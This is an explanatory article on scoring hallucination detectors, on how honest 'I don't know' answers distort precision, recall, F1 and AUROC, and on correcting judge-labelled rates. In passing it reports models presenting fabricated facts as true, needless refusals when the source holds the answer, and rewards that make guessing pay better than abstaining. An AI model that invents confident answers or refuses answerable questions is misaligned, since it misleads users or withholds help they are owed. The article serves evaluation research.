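# Evaluating hallucination detectors: precision, recall and false positives on honest "I don't know" answers

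## What a hallucination detector has to decide

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes produce fluent statements that are false or unsupported by their sources, and present them as fact. Researchers call these statements hallucinations. A hallucination detector is a program that flags a model's answer if it seems to contain one. Developers test a detector on answers they already know to be sound or hallucinated, counting the hallucinations it catches and the sound answers it flags by mistake. An honest "I don't know" is a sound answer, but it is awkward to count.

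In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. Three attempts produced three different dates, all wrong, and a detector should flag every one. If the model had replied "I don't know", the user would still lack the date but would hold no false belief about it. A detector should not flag that reply, but one with a good overall score still might.

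### What goes in, what comes out, and who uses it

A detector always receives the model's answer, usually the question, and often evidence. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a comparative study of the field's test sets, lists the forms that evidence can take: a document supplied with the question, passages retrieved by a search, or knowledge of the world as of some date. Some detectors also need the model's word probabilities or internal activations, so they cannot be used on models that a company offers only through an online interface.

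A hallucination detector usually outputs a score, and a higher score means a more suspicious answer. The operator picks a threshold, and the detector flags every answer that scores above it. Some detectors score the whole answer. Others score single phrases or claims and then need a rule for combining the results, such as flagging the whole answer if it contains one bad claim. Belikova and Rykov treat the threshold and this rule as part of what a test measures, so two published results for "hallucination detection" may describe quite different tasks.

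Detectors fall into three broad families:

- Some compare the answer with a text, such as a source document or search results, and flag what the text does not support.
- Some are LLM judges: a language model receives a prompt with the question, the answer and perhaps some evidence, and returns a verdict.
- Some read the model's own uncertainty, from its word probabilities, its activations, or the disagreement among several answers to the same question.

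Other papers group detection methods differently. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) has only two groups, based on whether a method uses outside evidence. *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) sorts methods by cost, since a judge adds a charge for every query and repeated sampling multiplies the cost of generating an answer.

A detector can filter a model's answers before they reach the user. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried a simple filter on four leading models of the time. Each model answered twice, then judged whether its answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. Both wrong and correct answers became rarer for all four models. A filter that also blocks honest abstentions may replace "I don't know" with an error message, or with another attempt that contains a guess.

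Detectors are also used to rank models by the share of each model's answers that they flag, and they can supply rewards in training. *Know Your Limits*, a 2025 survey of abstention research by Wen, Yao and colleagues, describes a reward function that scores an abstention above an incorrect answer. If the detector behind such a reward flags abstentions as fabrications, both get the same reward. The model then gets more reward by guessing, because guesses are sometimes right.

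### Groundedness and factuality

An answer can fail on groundedness or on factuality, and the two are largely independent. An answer is grounded (many papers say "faithful") if a given source text supports it. It is factual if it is true of the world, regardless of any text.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a hallucination benchmark, separates groundedness from factuality with a doctored document which states that the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. The user asks where, according to the document, the Games took place, and the model answers Paris. A groundedness detector should flag this answer because the document does not support it, while a factuality detector should pass it because it is true. If the model had answered Mars, the two verdicts should be reversed.

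Real cases are seldom clear-cut. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) gives the example of an answer about the side effects of aspirin. The retrieved passage supports three of the answer's four claims. The fourth, that aspirin helps prevent heart attacks in some patients, is medically correct but isn't in the passage, so the answer scores 75% for groundedness.

The word "hallucination" has been used for both failures, and authors differ over which one they mean. Bang and colleagues define it as a mismatch with the model's input or its training data. By their definition, a model whose training data end in September 2023 is out of date, but not hallucinating, when it names Tokyo as the latest Summer Games. Kalai and his co-authors use the word for plausible falsehoods. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) gives two rival criteria. One marks an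 answer as hallucinated if it contains any claim that the reference does not support. The other does so only if a claim contradicts the reference or is untrue. The broad sense, a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact, works for both failures as long as each test states which one it checks.

An honest "I don't know" says nothing false about the world, but no source document supports it either, and a detector that flags unsupported statements may flag it for that reason alone. A score like Commey's, which divides supported claims by all claims, is undefined for this reply because the reply makes no claims, so both numbers are zero.

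### Abstention comes in degrees

Wen and colleagues define abstention as refusal to answer and assign each response a value between 0 (a plain answer) and 1 (a full abstention), with partial abstentions in between. They list five kinds of wording: a model may say that it cannot assist, dispute the question, set out several views without choosing, answer cautiously with a disclaimer about risk, or decline to give a concrete answer for lack of knowledge or certainty. A model may abstain because the question has no answer, because it does not know the answer, or because answering may conflict with human values, as with a dangerous request. For hallucination detectors, the relevant abstentions are those due to missing knowledge or missing evidence; refusals on safety grounds are a separate subject.

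Replies that fall between a clear answer and a clear abstention are difficult to classify. Wen and colleagues count a reply such as "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be..." as partial abstention. Tests that need a yes-or-no label draw the line in different places. The grading prompt of *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of whether models decline unanswerable questions, lists "I am not sure" as an example of abstention and accepts other expressions of high uncertainty. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025), which tests question answering by robots, instructs its grader not to count a best guess such as "Most likely red" as abstention.

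Hedges and abstentions can be distinguished by the content of the reply, regardless of its tone. A reply is a hedge if it gives the requested information, however much doubt it expresses, and an abstention if it doesn't give it. An abstention is justified when the model doesn't know the answer or the source doesn't contain it.

### One question, six answers

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) presents SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short factual questions. One question is on what date the RIAA, the American record-industry association, certified Carrie Underwood's album *Cry Pretty* as Gold. The reference answer is October 23, 2018. Below are six replies that a model might give, using a wrong date invented for this example.

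| Kind of answer | Reply | Correct? | Hallucination? | A good detector should |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | "October 23, 2018." | Yes | No | pass it |
| Fabricated | "March 3, 2019." | No | Yes | flag it |
| Justified abstention | "I don't know." (The model lacks the date and has no source.) | No | No | pass it |
| Hedged and correct | "I'm not sure, but I think it was October 23, 2018." | Yes | No | pass it |
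| Hedged and wrong | "I'm not sure, but I think it was March 3, 2019." | No | Yes | flag it |
| Needless refusal | "I don't know." (An article giving the date was in the prompt.) | No | No | pass it, and leave the fault to another measure |

The verdicts on the hedged replies follow the rules of SimpleQA, in which Wei and colleagues grade answers as correct, incorrect or not attempted. An answer is correct if it contains the reference answer and doesn't contradict it, and incorrect if it contradicts the reference, "even if the contradiction is hedged". The grading prompt of *LiveNewsBench* (2026), a test of web search on recent news, also permits hedging and guessing as long as the right answer is fully there. The hedged wrong date is the most debatable entry in the table, because the model did warn the user. We count it as a hallucination because the model still gave a false date as its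 answer, but a definition that covered only confident errors would exclude it.

A justified abstention and a needless refusal can both read "I don't know", so only the circumstances tell them apart. A hallucination detector need not distinguish them, since neither reply invents anything. A needless refusal is still a failure to be useful, and Wen and colleagues describe a measure for it, the share of answerable questions on which the model abstains.

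A reply that looks like a refusal can also be a hallucination. If the model's reply is "the article does not give the date" when the article does give it, the reply is a false statement about the article. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) found replies of this type in *SimpleQA Verified*, a cleaned-up version of the benchmark. They had the grading model mark each answer ten times, then read the answers whose marks varied most. Recurring patterns included soft refusals, hedges and claims that the information does not exist. One question was how many years a character in the series *Severance* had worked in his department. The reference answer is 7, but the model replied that the show never states an exact number. That reply can be read as an abstention or as a false claim about the show, and the grader's marks were inconsistent on whether the model had attempted an answer.

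Apart from such cases, "not correct" and "hallucinated" give the same verdict on every row of the table except the two where the model says "I don't know". In practice those rows can hold most of the data. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) sets two of the company's models side by side on SimpleQA:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
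| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

The two models have nearly equal shares of answers that are not correct, 76% and 78%, but one model's share of wrong answers is almost three times the other's. Labelling every gpt-5-thinking-mini answer that was not correct as a hallucination would produce two false labels for each true one.

*KGHaluBench* (2026) classifies answers about people, places and other entities as aligned with the facts, hallucinated or abstained. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B were both aligned on 38.80% of questions, but Llama hallucinated on 30.00% and Gemma on 58.67%, because Llama abstained more often. Some other models in the benchmark declined about half of all questions. That is a poor result for anyone who wanted answers, but a hallucination detector should not be expected to report it.

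### Flags against truth

To score a detector, a tester compares its flags with labels that mark which answers are hallucinations. Each answer counts as a true positive, false positive, true negative or false negative. "Positive" means "flagged as a hallucination", so a true positive is a hallucination that the detector flagged.

| | The answer is a hallucination | The answer is not a hallucination |
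|---|---|---|
| Detector flags it | True positive: a fabrication caught | False positive: a correct answer or an honest "I don't know" flagged |
| Detector passes it | False negative: a fabrication missed | True negative: a sound answer let through |

Precision is the share of flagged answers that are hallucinations. Recall is the share of hallucinations that the detector flags. The false-positive rate is the share of answers without hallucinations that it flags. On the six replies about *Cry Pretty*, a detector that flagged every reply that wasn't correct would catch both hallucinations but also flag both "I don't know" replies, giving it 100% recall and 50% precision.

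A fourth figure, the abstention false-positive rate, is the share of justified abstentions that the detector flags. It is needed because the other three don't show which kinds of answers the detector gets wrong. This rate excludes needless refusals, but the general false-positive rate includes them because they contain no hallucination.

The choice of positive class is a convention that varies between papers. Kalai and colleagues mark valid answers with a plus sign and errors with a minus. Commey uses "false positive" for a model's refusal of a harmless request, which is the model's mistake and involves no detector. Wen and colleagues define abstention precision as the share of a model's abstentions that were right, which also evaluates the model. A paper may therefore report high abstention precision without having tested a hallucination detector on any "I don't know" answers.

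## Precision, recall and false positives when some answers are "I don't know"

A hallucination detector's reported precision depends on how testers treat "I don't know" answers. They can exclude these answers, count them as sound, or count them as errors that the detector should catch. This choice alone can double the reported precision.

### The formulas

Write TP, FP, TN and FN for the numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark for detectors, defines precision and recall in the standard way, and the other rates follow the same pattern:

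- precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- false-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)
- abstention false-positive rate = flagged justified abstentions / all justified abstentions
- prevalence = (TP + FN) / all answers

Work on LLM judges often borrows two words from medical testing: "sensitivity" for recall and "specificity" for one minus the false-positive rate.

Precision is calculated from both hallucinations and sound answers, so unlike recall and the false-positive rate, it also depends on how many of each the model produced.

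### One detector, three precisions

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and a detector treats them as follows. All the numbers are invented.

| Kind of answer | Number | Share flagged | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 700 | 5% | 35 | 665 |
| Hallucinated | 100 | 80% | 80 | 20 |
| Justified abstention | 200 | 40% | 80 | 120 |
| All | 1,000 | 19.5% | 195 | 805 |

The detector flags as many honest abstentions as hallucinations. Whether its scores reveal this depends on how the testers treat the abstentions:

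| What testers do with abstentions | Precision | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 80/115 = 69.6% | 80/100 = 80% | 35/700 = 5% |
| Count them as non-hallucinations | 80/195 = 41.0% | 80/100 = 80% | 115/900 = 12.8% |
| Count them as errors to be caught | 160/195 = 82.1% | 160/300 = 53.3% | 35/700 = 5% |

All three treatments occur in practice. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 16 detectors on 17 datasets, uses a language model to label each answer as correct, hallucination or abstention, then excludes the abstentions from scoring. A detector would therefore get the same score whether it flagged every "I don't know" or none of them.

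Both criteria in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* count abstentions as non-hallucinations, because a bare "I don't know" contains no claim. Of the three treatments, only this one lowers a detector's precision for flagging an honest abstention.

*Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) gives refusals and true hallucinations the same label, because the goal is to surface a factually correct response where one exists. The authors searched the responses for phrases such as "don't know" and "unable" and found them in only a small proportion, so most responses with that label are hallucinations. In the invented example, however, 200 of the 300 "errors" are honest abstentions. Using one label makes sense for a system that retries whenever it has no correct answer, but the resulting 82.1% is the precision of detecting unhelpful answers.

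### Precision falls as a model becomes more honest

Now suppose the developers retrain the model, and it abstains on 80 of the 100 questions where it used to hallucinate. It now gives 700 correct answers, 20 hallucinations and 280 justified abstentions. The same detector still flags 80% of hallucinations, 5% of correct answers and 40% of abstentions, which comes to 16 hallucinations, 35 correct answers and 112 abstentions. If abstentions count as non-hallucinations, precision is 16/163, or 9.8%, down from 41.0%.

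With r for recall, f for the false-positive rate and π for prevalence, precision can be written as:

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

Most of the fall in precision comes from the lower prevalence. If f stayed at 12.8%, a drop in prevalence from 10% to 2% would bring precision down to 11.3%. The rest comes from f, which rises to 15.0% because abstentions make up 29% of the sound answers instead of 22%.

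The prevalence effect remains if we leave out the abstentions, with precision still falling from 69.6% to 31.4%. Counting them as errors nearly hides the effect. Precision then falls only from 82.1% to 78.5%, because there are still 300 "errors". A team that tracked only precision could conclude that its detector had broken when its model had improved.

Test sets with equal numbers of sound and hallucinated answers have the opposite effect. *Delulu* (2026), a benchmark of hallucinated code completions, computes precision from equal numbers of correct and hallucinated completions, and its six best judges have a precision between 0.934 and 0.986. The invented detector would have a precision of 94.1% on such a set, compared with 69.6% on the first model's answers with abstentions left out.

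*MAM-AI* (2026), a study of a medical question-answering app for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, shows how flagged refusals can distort the picture in practice. Its author gave several models the same 2,989 questions along with guideline passages that answered them. Lynx-70B, a purpose-built hallucination detector, checked every answer, and GPT-5 then sorted the flagged ones by cause. The passages contained the answers, so refusals here were needless, but they still invented nothing. For one model, Gemma 3n, the results under two prompts were:

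| Cause of the flag | Original prompt | Prompt meant to reduce deflection |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction or unsupported addition | 187 | 193 |
| Omission | 47 | 30 |
| Refusal | 14 | 103 |

The number of genuine hallucinations hardly changed, but the number of flags in these categories rose from 248 to 326, almost entirely because Lynx flagged more refusals. By these counts, precision fell from 75% to 59%. The paper elsewhere gives Lynx's precision as 0.36 to 0.57, which is lower than the counts imply, so the exact levels are doubtful. The counts also leave out refusals that Lynx didn't flag, so they can't show what share of all refusals it flagged.

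### Why the flagged share is a poor measure of hallucination

Developers who rank models by the share of answers that a detector flags are measuring this:

flagged share = recall × prevalence + false-positive rate × (1 − prevalence)

For the first model, the measured rate is 0.80 × 0.10 + 0.128 × 0.90 = 19.5%, almost twice the true rate of 10%. For the retrained model, it is 0.80 × 0.02 + 0.15 × 0.98 = 16.3%, about eight times the true rate of 2%. Retraining removed four fifths of the hallucinations, but the measured rate fell by only a sixth. Per 1,000 answers, eliminating 80 hallucinations removed 64 flags, but the 80 new abstentions added 32.

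This is a simple case of what demographers call a Kitagawa decomposition, which splits a change in an overall rate into a part due to the mix of cases and a part due to the rates within each kind of case. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (2026) applies it to refusals. When a system switches to a different search component, the model may refuse more often because it receives more passages that lack the answer, or because it treats the same kind of passage differently. In the invented example, the rates within each kind are constant, so the whole change comes from the mix.

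Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that, for LLM judges in general, the raw rate is too high when the true rate is low and too low when the true rate is high. In the notation used here, the raw and true rates are equal when prevalence is f / (f + 1 − r), which is 39% for the first model. Below that prevalence, false flags outnumber missed hallucinations.

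The distortion is worst for rare events. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) considers content that makes up 0.1% of what users see. A labeller that catches 90% of it and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everything else reports a rate 90% too high. As models hallucinate less, the detector's false-positive rate on abstentions increasingly affects the measured hallucination rate.

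A measured hallucination rate can also be right by accident. In one comparison in *The Labeling Problem*, the judge GPT-5-nano labelled 300 answers, with 24 false positives and 24 false negatives. The errors cancelled out, so the rate calculated from its labels matched the human one exactly, although 48 labels were wrong.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

If testers know the detector's recall and false-positive rate, they can work backwards from the flagged share to the true rate. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the method in 1978 for medical screening tests. With p for the flagged share, the derivation takes three lines:

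p = rπ + f(1 − π)

p = f + (r − f)π

π = (p − f) / (r − f)

Lee and colleagues apply it to LLM judges. Humans label a sample of answers that the judge has also labelled, and the comparison gives estimates of r and f. These then correct the judge's rate on a much larger unlabelled set. For the first model, whose exact false-positive rate is 12.78%, the correction recovers the truth:

(0.195 − 0.1278) / (0.80 − 0.1278) = 0.100, or 10%

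It is tempting to reuse r and f for the next model, since the detector is the same and human labels are expensive. For the retrained model this gives:

(0.163 − 0.1278) / (0.80 − 0.1278) = 0.052, or 5.2%

The true rate is 2%. The correction fails because the 12.78% error rate is an average of 5% on correct answers and 40% on abstentions, weighted by how often the first model gave each. Lee and colleagues prove that their estimate remains valid when the true rate changes, provided the judge's error rate for each true label stays the same. Here the label "not hallucinated" covers both correct answers and abstentions, so the error rate for that label changes with their proportions. Lee and colleagues say that answer length, style and type of prompt could break the assumption in the same way.

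Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the size of the error from borrowed rates. If recall is the same for both models, the formula reduces to:

error = (1 − π)(f_new − f_old) / (r − f_old)

For the retrained model that is 0.98 × 0.0222 / 0.672, or 3.2 percentage points, which accounts for the gap between 2% and 5.2%.

A larger shift towards abstention can reverse a ranking. Suppose a third model gives 400 correct answers, 20 hallucinations and 580 justified abstentions. The detector flags 26.8% of its answers, and correcting that figure with the borrowed rates gives an estimated hallucination rate of 20.9%. The model therefore appears to hallucinate twice as often as the first one, although it actually does so a fifth as often.

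Fiedler found a reversal of this kind in real data, though abstention was not the cause. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, the model Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. But in the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, Gemma was 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the judge's error rates on Qwen's answers widened that gap to 33 points. The judge had accepted 99% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's, and the correction amplified that difference.

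### Making the correction work with abstentions

The direct fix is to label a sample from each model being compared. With the retrained model's own false-positive rate of 15.0%, the formula gives (0.163 − 0.150) / (0.80 − 0.150) = 2%, which is correct.

Lee and colleagues suggest a cheaper route for factors such as answer length: divide the answers into groups, correct within each group, then combine the results. The same idea works for abstentions. Abstentions contain no hallucinations, so the tester can set them aside and correct only the remaining answers. The retrained model has 720 of these, of which the detector flags 51, or 7.08%:

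(0.0708 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.0278

That is 2.78% of 720 answers, or 20 hallucinations, which is correct. The same two error rates give 100 hallucinations among the first model's 800 remaining answers, so the tester can reuse the rates after all. But the method requires a reliable way to recognise abstentions among unlabelled answers. A false "the article does not give the date" would be grouped with the abstentions and left out of the hallucination count.

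The method can be generalised to a judge that returns three verdicts (correct, hallucinated or abstained). Lee and colleagues replace the two error rates with a table showing how often the judge gives each verdict to each true kind of answer, then invert that table. This requires more labelling, because the table has more entries to estimate and each kind of answer needs enough examples.

Fiedler prefers prediction-powered inference, a different family of methods. The simplest form adds the average difference between human and judge labels on a small labelled sample to the judge's rate on the large set. For the retrained model, the judge's rate is 16.3% and human labels would on average be 14.3 points lower, which again gives 2%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compares Rogan–Gladen with refined estimators of this kind, which Fiedler reports are more efficient.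 In the biology comparison they at least put the right model ahead, but by about 14 points when the true gap was 4.8. They also need human-labelled answers from the model under test. A tester who used the first model's difference of 9.5 points instead would get 6.8%, which is even further from the truth than 5.2%.

Several recent studies show how well the correction works in practice:

- *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to decide whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism. The judge had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. Raw rates near 20% moved by less than a point, while those between 5% and 8% shifted most. By the formula, a raw rate of 5% becomes about 2%.
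- *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) measured how often models recommend items that are not in a catalogue. For one catalogue the estimate of specificity rested on just three labelled examples, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero.
- *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of conversations in which the judge flagged nothing, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. With p at zero, the formula cannot give a positive rate.
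- *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected two test conditions separately, and the difference between them shrank from 11.3 points to 3.2. The uncertainty interval included zero, so the authors drew no headline conclusion from it.

Much of this fragility comes from dividing by r − f, which magnifies every error in the estimates when it is small. This difference, known as Youden's J, equals sensitivity plus specificity minus one and measures how well the detector separates the two classes. Fiedler recommends reporting it for each model and making weaker claims when it is low or differs between models.

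A corrected hallucination rate depends as much on the human or automatic labels behind it as on the formula. *MAM-AI* tried to account for the hallucinations that Lynx missed. GPT-5 re-checked 50 passed answers for each combination of model and prompt, and the results were extrapolated to all the passed answers. For one combination, the estimated hallucination rate rose from 0.97%, the lowest in the study, to 96.0%, the highest. That model wrote the longest answers, and GPT-5 had counted sound medical detail as unsupported whenever it was missing from three short passages. The author kept the uncorrected figure as the main result.

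### What AUROC, average precision and F1 hide

Precision and recall describe a detector at one threshold. Researchers often prefer a single number that covers all thresholds, most commonly AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen hallucination gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound answer, with ties counting half. A perfect detector gets 1, and random guessing gets 0.5. Both *HalluScan* and *OpenHalDet* use AUROC as their main metric.

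AUROC doesn't depend on prevalence, which makes it suitable for comparing detectors across datasets. But if abstentions count as sound answers, it is a weighted average of two different abilities. Suppose the invented detector ranks a hallucination above a correct answer 93% of the time, but above an abstention only 75% of the time. Of the first model's 900 sound answers, 700 are correct and 200 are abstentions, so:

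AUROC = (700/900) × 0.93 + (200/900) × 0.75 = 0.89

A detector that scored 0.89 against both kinds would have the same AUROC. For the retrained model, AUROC is 0.88, almost unchanged, while precision falls from 41.0% to 9.8%. If the testers leave abstentions out, AUROC is 0.93 and the results no longer reveal the weakness. AUROC also covers every threshold at once, so it cannot show that the detector flags 40% of abstentions at the threshold in use.

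Average precision summarises the curve of precision against recall, and is also called AUPRC, the area under that curve. It is the average of the precision values measured at each hallucination, going down a list of answers sorted from most to least suspicious. Unlike AUROC, it has no fixed chance level. A detector that scores answers at random gets roughly the prevalence, which in the invented example is 12.5% with abstentions left out, 10% with abstentions counted as non-hallucinations, and 30% with abstentions counted as errors.

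*A Benchmark for Hallucination Detection in VLMs for Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2026) tests detectors on models that answer questions about medical images. Its results show that average precision can be misleading when a model hallucinates often. One model hallucinated on 76.5% of questions, so random scores would have an average precision of about 76.5% and an AUROC of 50%. On that model, a detector called RadFlag did worse on both measures, with an average precision of 73% and an AUROC of 37%.

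F1 combines precision and recall at one threshold through their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

*HalluScan* computes it at the threshold that works best on a separate validation set. True negatives do not appear in the formula, so a detector earns no direct credit for passing an honest abstention. The treatment of abstentions can even decide which of two detectors wins. Compare the invented detector with a rival that flags the same hallucinations and correct answers but no abstentions:

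| What testers do with abstentions | F1 of the detector that flags 40% of abstentions | F1 of the rival that flags none |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 74.4% | 74.4% |
| Count them as non-hallucinations | 54.2% | 74.4% |
| Count them as errors to be caught | 64.6% | 38.6% |

The rival detector is better by any reasonable standard for hallucination detection, yet it ties under one way of scoring "I don't know" answers and falls far behind under another. A developer who chose detectors or thresholds by F1, counting abstentions as errors, would favor those that flag "I don't know".

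### Reporting a rate for each kind of answer

The invented detector wrongly flags 35 correct answers and 80 abstentions. A detector that flagged 115 correct answers and no abstentions would have the same precision, recall, false-positive rate and F1, even when abstentions count as non-hallucinations. These metrics therefore can't distinguish a detector that penalises honesty from one that blocks useful information, although the two need different fixes.

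*Delulu* reports the share of right completions that each judge accepts and the share of hallucinated ones that it rejects, then derives precision, recall and F1 from those two rates. With abstentions the same approach takes three rates, plus the number of answers behind each, which also determines how precise the rates are. Anyone can then calculate the precision to expect for a different mix of answers:

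precision = flagged hallucinations / (flagged hallucinations + flagged correct answers + flagged abstentions)

Suppose 1,000 responses from a cautious model include 500 correct answers, 50 hallucinations and 450 justified abstentions. The invented detector would flag 40 hallucinations, 25 correct answers and 180 abstentions, for a precision of 16.3%. Cutting its false-positive rate on abstentions from 40% to 5% would raise precision on the same responses to 45.7% without changing recall.

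## Where the correct labels come from

To calculate precision or recall, testers must know which answers are hallucinations. Usually another program labels the answers instead of a person, and testers treat its labels as correct. If that program labels "I don't know" as a hallucination, a detector loses recall for every honest abstention it doesn't flag.

### From a question to a label

Most tests on general-knowledge questions follow the same steps:

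1. Testers take a set of questions with short reference answers, such as TriviaQA, a large collection of trivia questions.
2. A language model answers each question in its own words.
3. A labelling program compares each answer with the reference and labels it as hallucinated or not.
4. The detector scores the same answers without seeing the references, and the testers compare its scores with the labels.

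In some test sets, the model reads a prewritten answer instead of writing its own, a practice called teacher forcing. *PARALLAX* (2026) found that an artifact of teacher forcing inflated AUROC by up to 0.43 in four of six widely used test sets. After controlling for this artifact, it found that most established detectors fell to nearly chance level.

Labelling rules differ from paper to paper. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, by Jorma Valjakka and three colleagues at the University of Helsinki, lists the rules behind five detectors published in 2024. Four of the papers measured how similar the answer was to the reference, mostly by counting shared words. One accepted an answer as correct if it scored above 0.3, while others required 0.5. The fifth used GPT-4 to judge whether the answer meant the same as the reference. OpenHalDet, the benchmark by Li and colleagues,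 gives its judge more information: all acceptable answers, any context and, where available, a list of known wrong answers.

### Two criteria behind one label

Valjakka and colleagues write their two criteria, groundedness and factuality, as formulas. Let a be the answer, R the reference, and claims(a) the set of factual claims in the answer. R ⊨ c means that the reference supports claim c, and R ⊨ ¬c means that it contradicts c. The label y is 1 for a hallucination and 0 otherwise:

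- groundedness: y = 1 if some c in claims(a) has R ⊭ c (the reference does not support it)
- factuality: y = 1 if some c in claims(a) has R ⊨ ¬c, or is a specific, checkable claim that is false

The paper's own names for these are "reference faithfulness" and "factual correctness".

The criteria often agree. For the question "What is the capital of France?", "Paris" gets a 0 under both and "Lyon" gets a 1. "Paris, founded in 1887" also gets a 1 under both, because the founding date is false. The criteria disagree when an answer adds something true that isn't in the reference. The reference answer to "The River Yarra flows through which city?" is "Melbourne". One model answered Melbourne and added that the city is the capital of Victoria. This answer is a hallucination by the groundedness criterion, because the reference doesn't mention Victoria, but it is sound by the factuality criterion,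 because the addition is true.

Groundedness is often the right target when a model is supposed to answer from a document. But the one-word reference answer "Melbourne" was not meant as a full account of the river, and a labeller that treats it as one will mark down any model that writes in full sentences.

### Nine hundred answers labelled by hand

To see how often this happens, Valjakka and colleagues took 300 questions in nearly equal numbers from TriviaQA, HotpotQA (questions that require combining several facts) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Three small open models, Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B, answered every question. One annotator labelled all 900 answers by the factuality criterion, checking the reference first, then Wikipedia or the web if the reference didn't settle a claim. By these labels, 44.7% of Llama's answers were hallucinations,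 38.0% of Gemma's and 51.0% of Mistral's.

A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the answers, and the two agreed on 271, or 90.3%. Two people labelling at random would also agree fairly often, so researchers usually report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With chance agreement of about 50%, κ was 0.808 (95% interval 0.729 to 0.879). This is strong agreement, but the annotators still disagreed on 29 answers, which would have counted as 29 errors if the second annotator had been a detector scored against the first.

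Seven LLM judges then evaluated the same answers. One prompt defined a hallucination by the groundedness criterion. Another used the factuality criterion and specified that a detail missing from the reference does not count as contradicted. The table shows the results for Mistral's 300 answers. Its false positives and false negatives are the judge's errors, not a detector's.

| Judge | Groundedness prompt: false positives / false negatives | κ | Factuality prompt: false positives / false negatives | κ |
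|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 144 / 0 | 0.021 | 40 / 17 | 0.619 |
| GPT-5-mini | 117 / 2 | 0.194 | 32 / 24 | 0.626 |
| GPT-5-nano | 72 / 19 | 0.389 | 23 / 37 | 0.601 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28 / 18 | 0.693 | 24 / 20 | 0.706 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89 / 28 | 0.213 | 34 / 52 | 0.428 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60 / 33 | 0.378 | 15 / 61 | 0.496 |
| Llama-3-8B | 65 / 43 | 0.278 | 2 / 117 | 0.218 |

Mistral gave 147 sound answers and 153 hallucinations. With the groundedness prompt, GPT-5.4 labelled 144 of the 147 sound answers as hallucinated, and its agreement with the annotator was barely above chance (κ = 0.021). Changing the criterion cut the false positives to 40 and raised κ to 0.619.

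Labels this skewed can rank a useless detector above a perfect one. GPT-5.4's groundedness labels mark 297 of the 300 answers as hallucinated. If testers had treated those labels as the truth about factuality, a perfect detector, which flags all 153 real hallucinations and nothing else, would have had a recall of 52% and an F1 of 68%. A detector that flagged every answer would have had an F1 of 99.5%. With the labels from the factuality prompt, the perfect detector would have had the higher F1, 83% to 74%.

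A more capable judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 were both leading models when the authors chose them, but with the groundedness prompt, one had 144 false positives and the other had 28. The factuality prompt doesn't suit every judge. Llama-3-8B passed a check on six simple cases with that prompt, but then missed 117 of Mistral's 153 hallucinations.

The factuality prompt was also longer and included a decision tree, which might have explained the improvement. To find out, the authors wrote a short factuality prompt and a groundedness prompt with a decision tree, then ran all four versions with GPT-5-mini on the 900 answers. The κ values were:

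| Criterion | Short prompt | Prompt with decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Groundedness | 0.409 | 0.305 |
| Factuality | 0.714 | 0.739 |

Changing the criterion made a large difference in both formats. Adding a decision tree helped slightly at best, and with the groundedness criterion it lowered agreement.

### Testing whether true additions cause the errors

If true additions cause the false positives, deleting them should make the false positives disappear. Valjakka and colleagues took 140 answers that both annotators considered sound and had another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, cut each one down to its core by only deleting words. Two of the shortened answers failed a human check, leaving 138 pairs. The average length fell from 48 words to 16.

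With the groundedness prompt, GPT-5-mini labelled 73 of the full answers (52.9%) as hallucinated, but only 32 of the shortened ones (23.2%). Shortening changed the label from hallucinated to sound for 45 answers and from sound to hallucinated for four. Elaboration therefore caused more than half of the 73 errors. The 32 errors on the shortened answers must have some other cause, since those answers contained little besides the answer itself.

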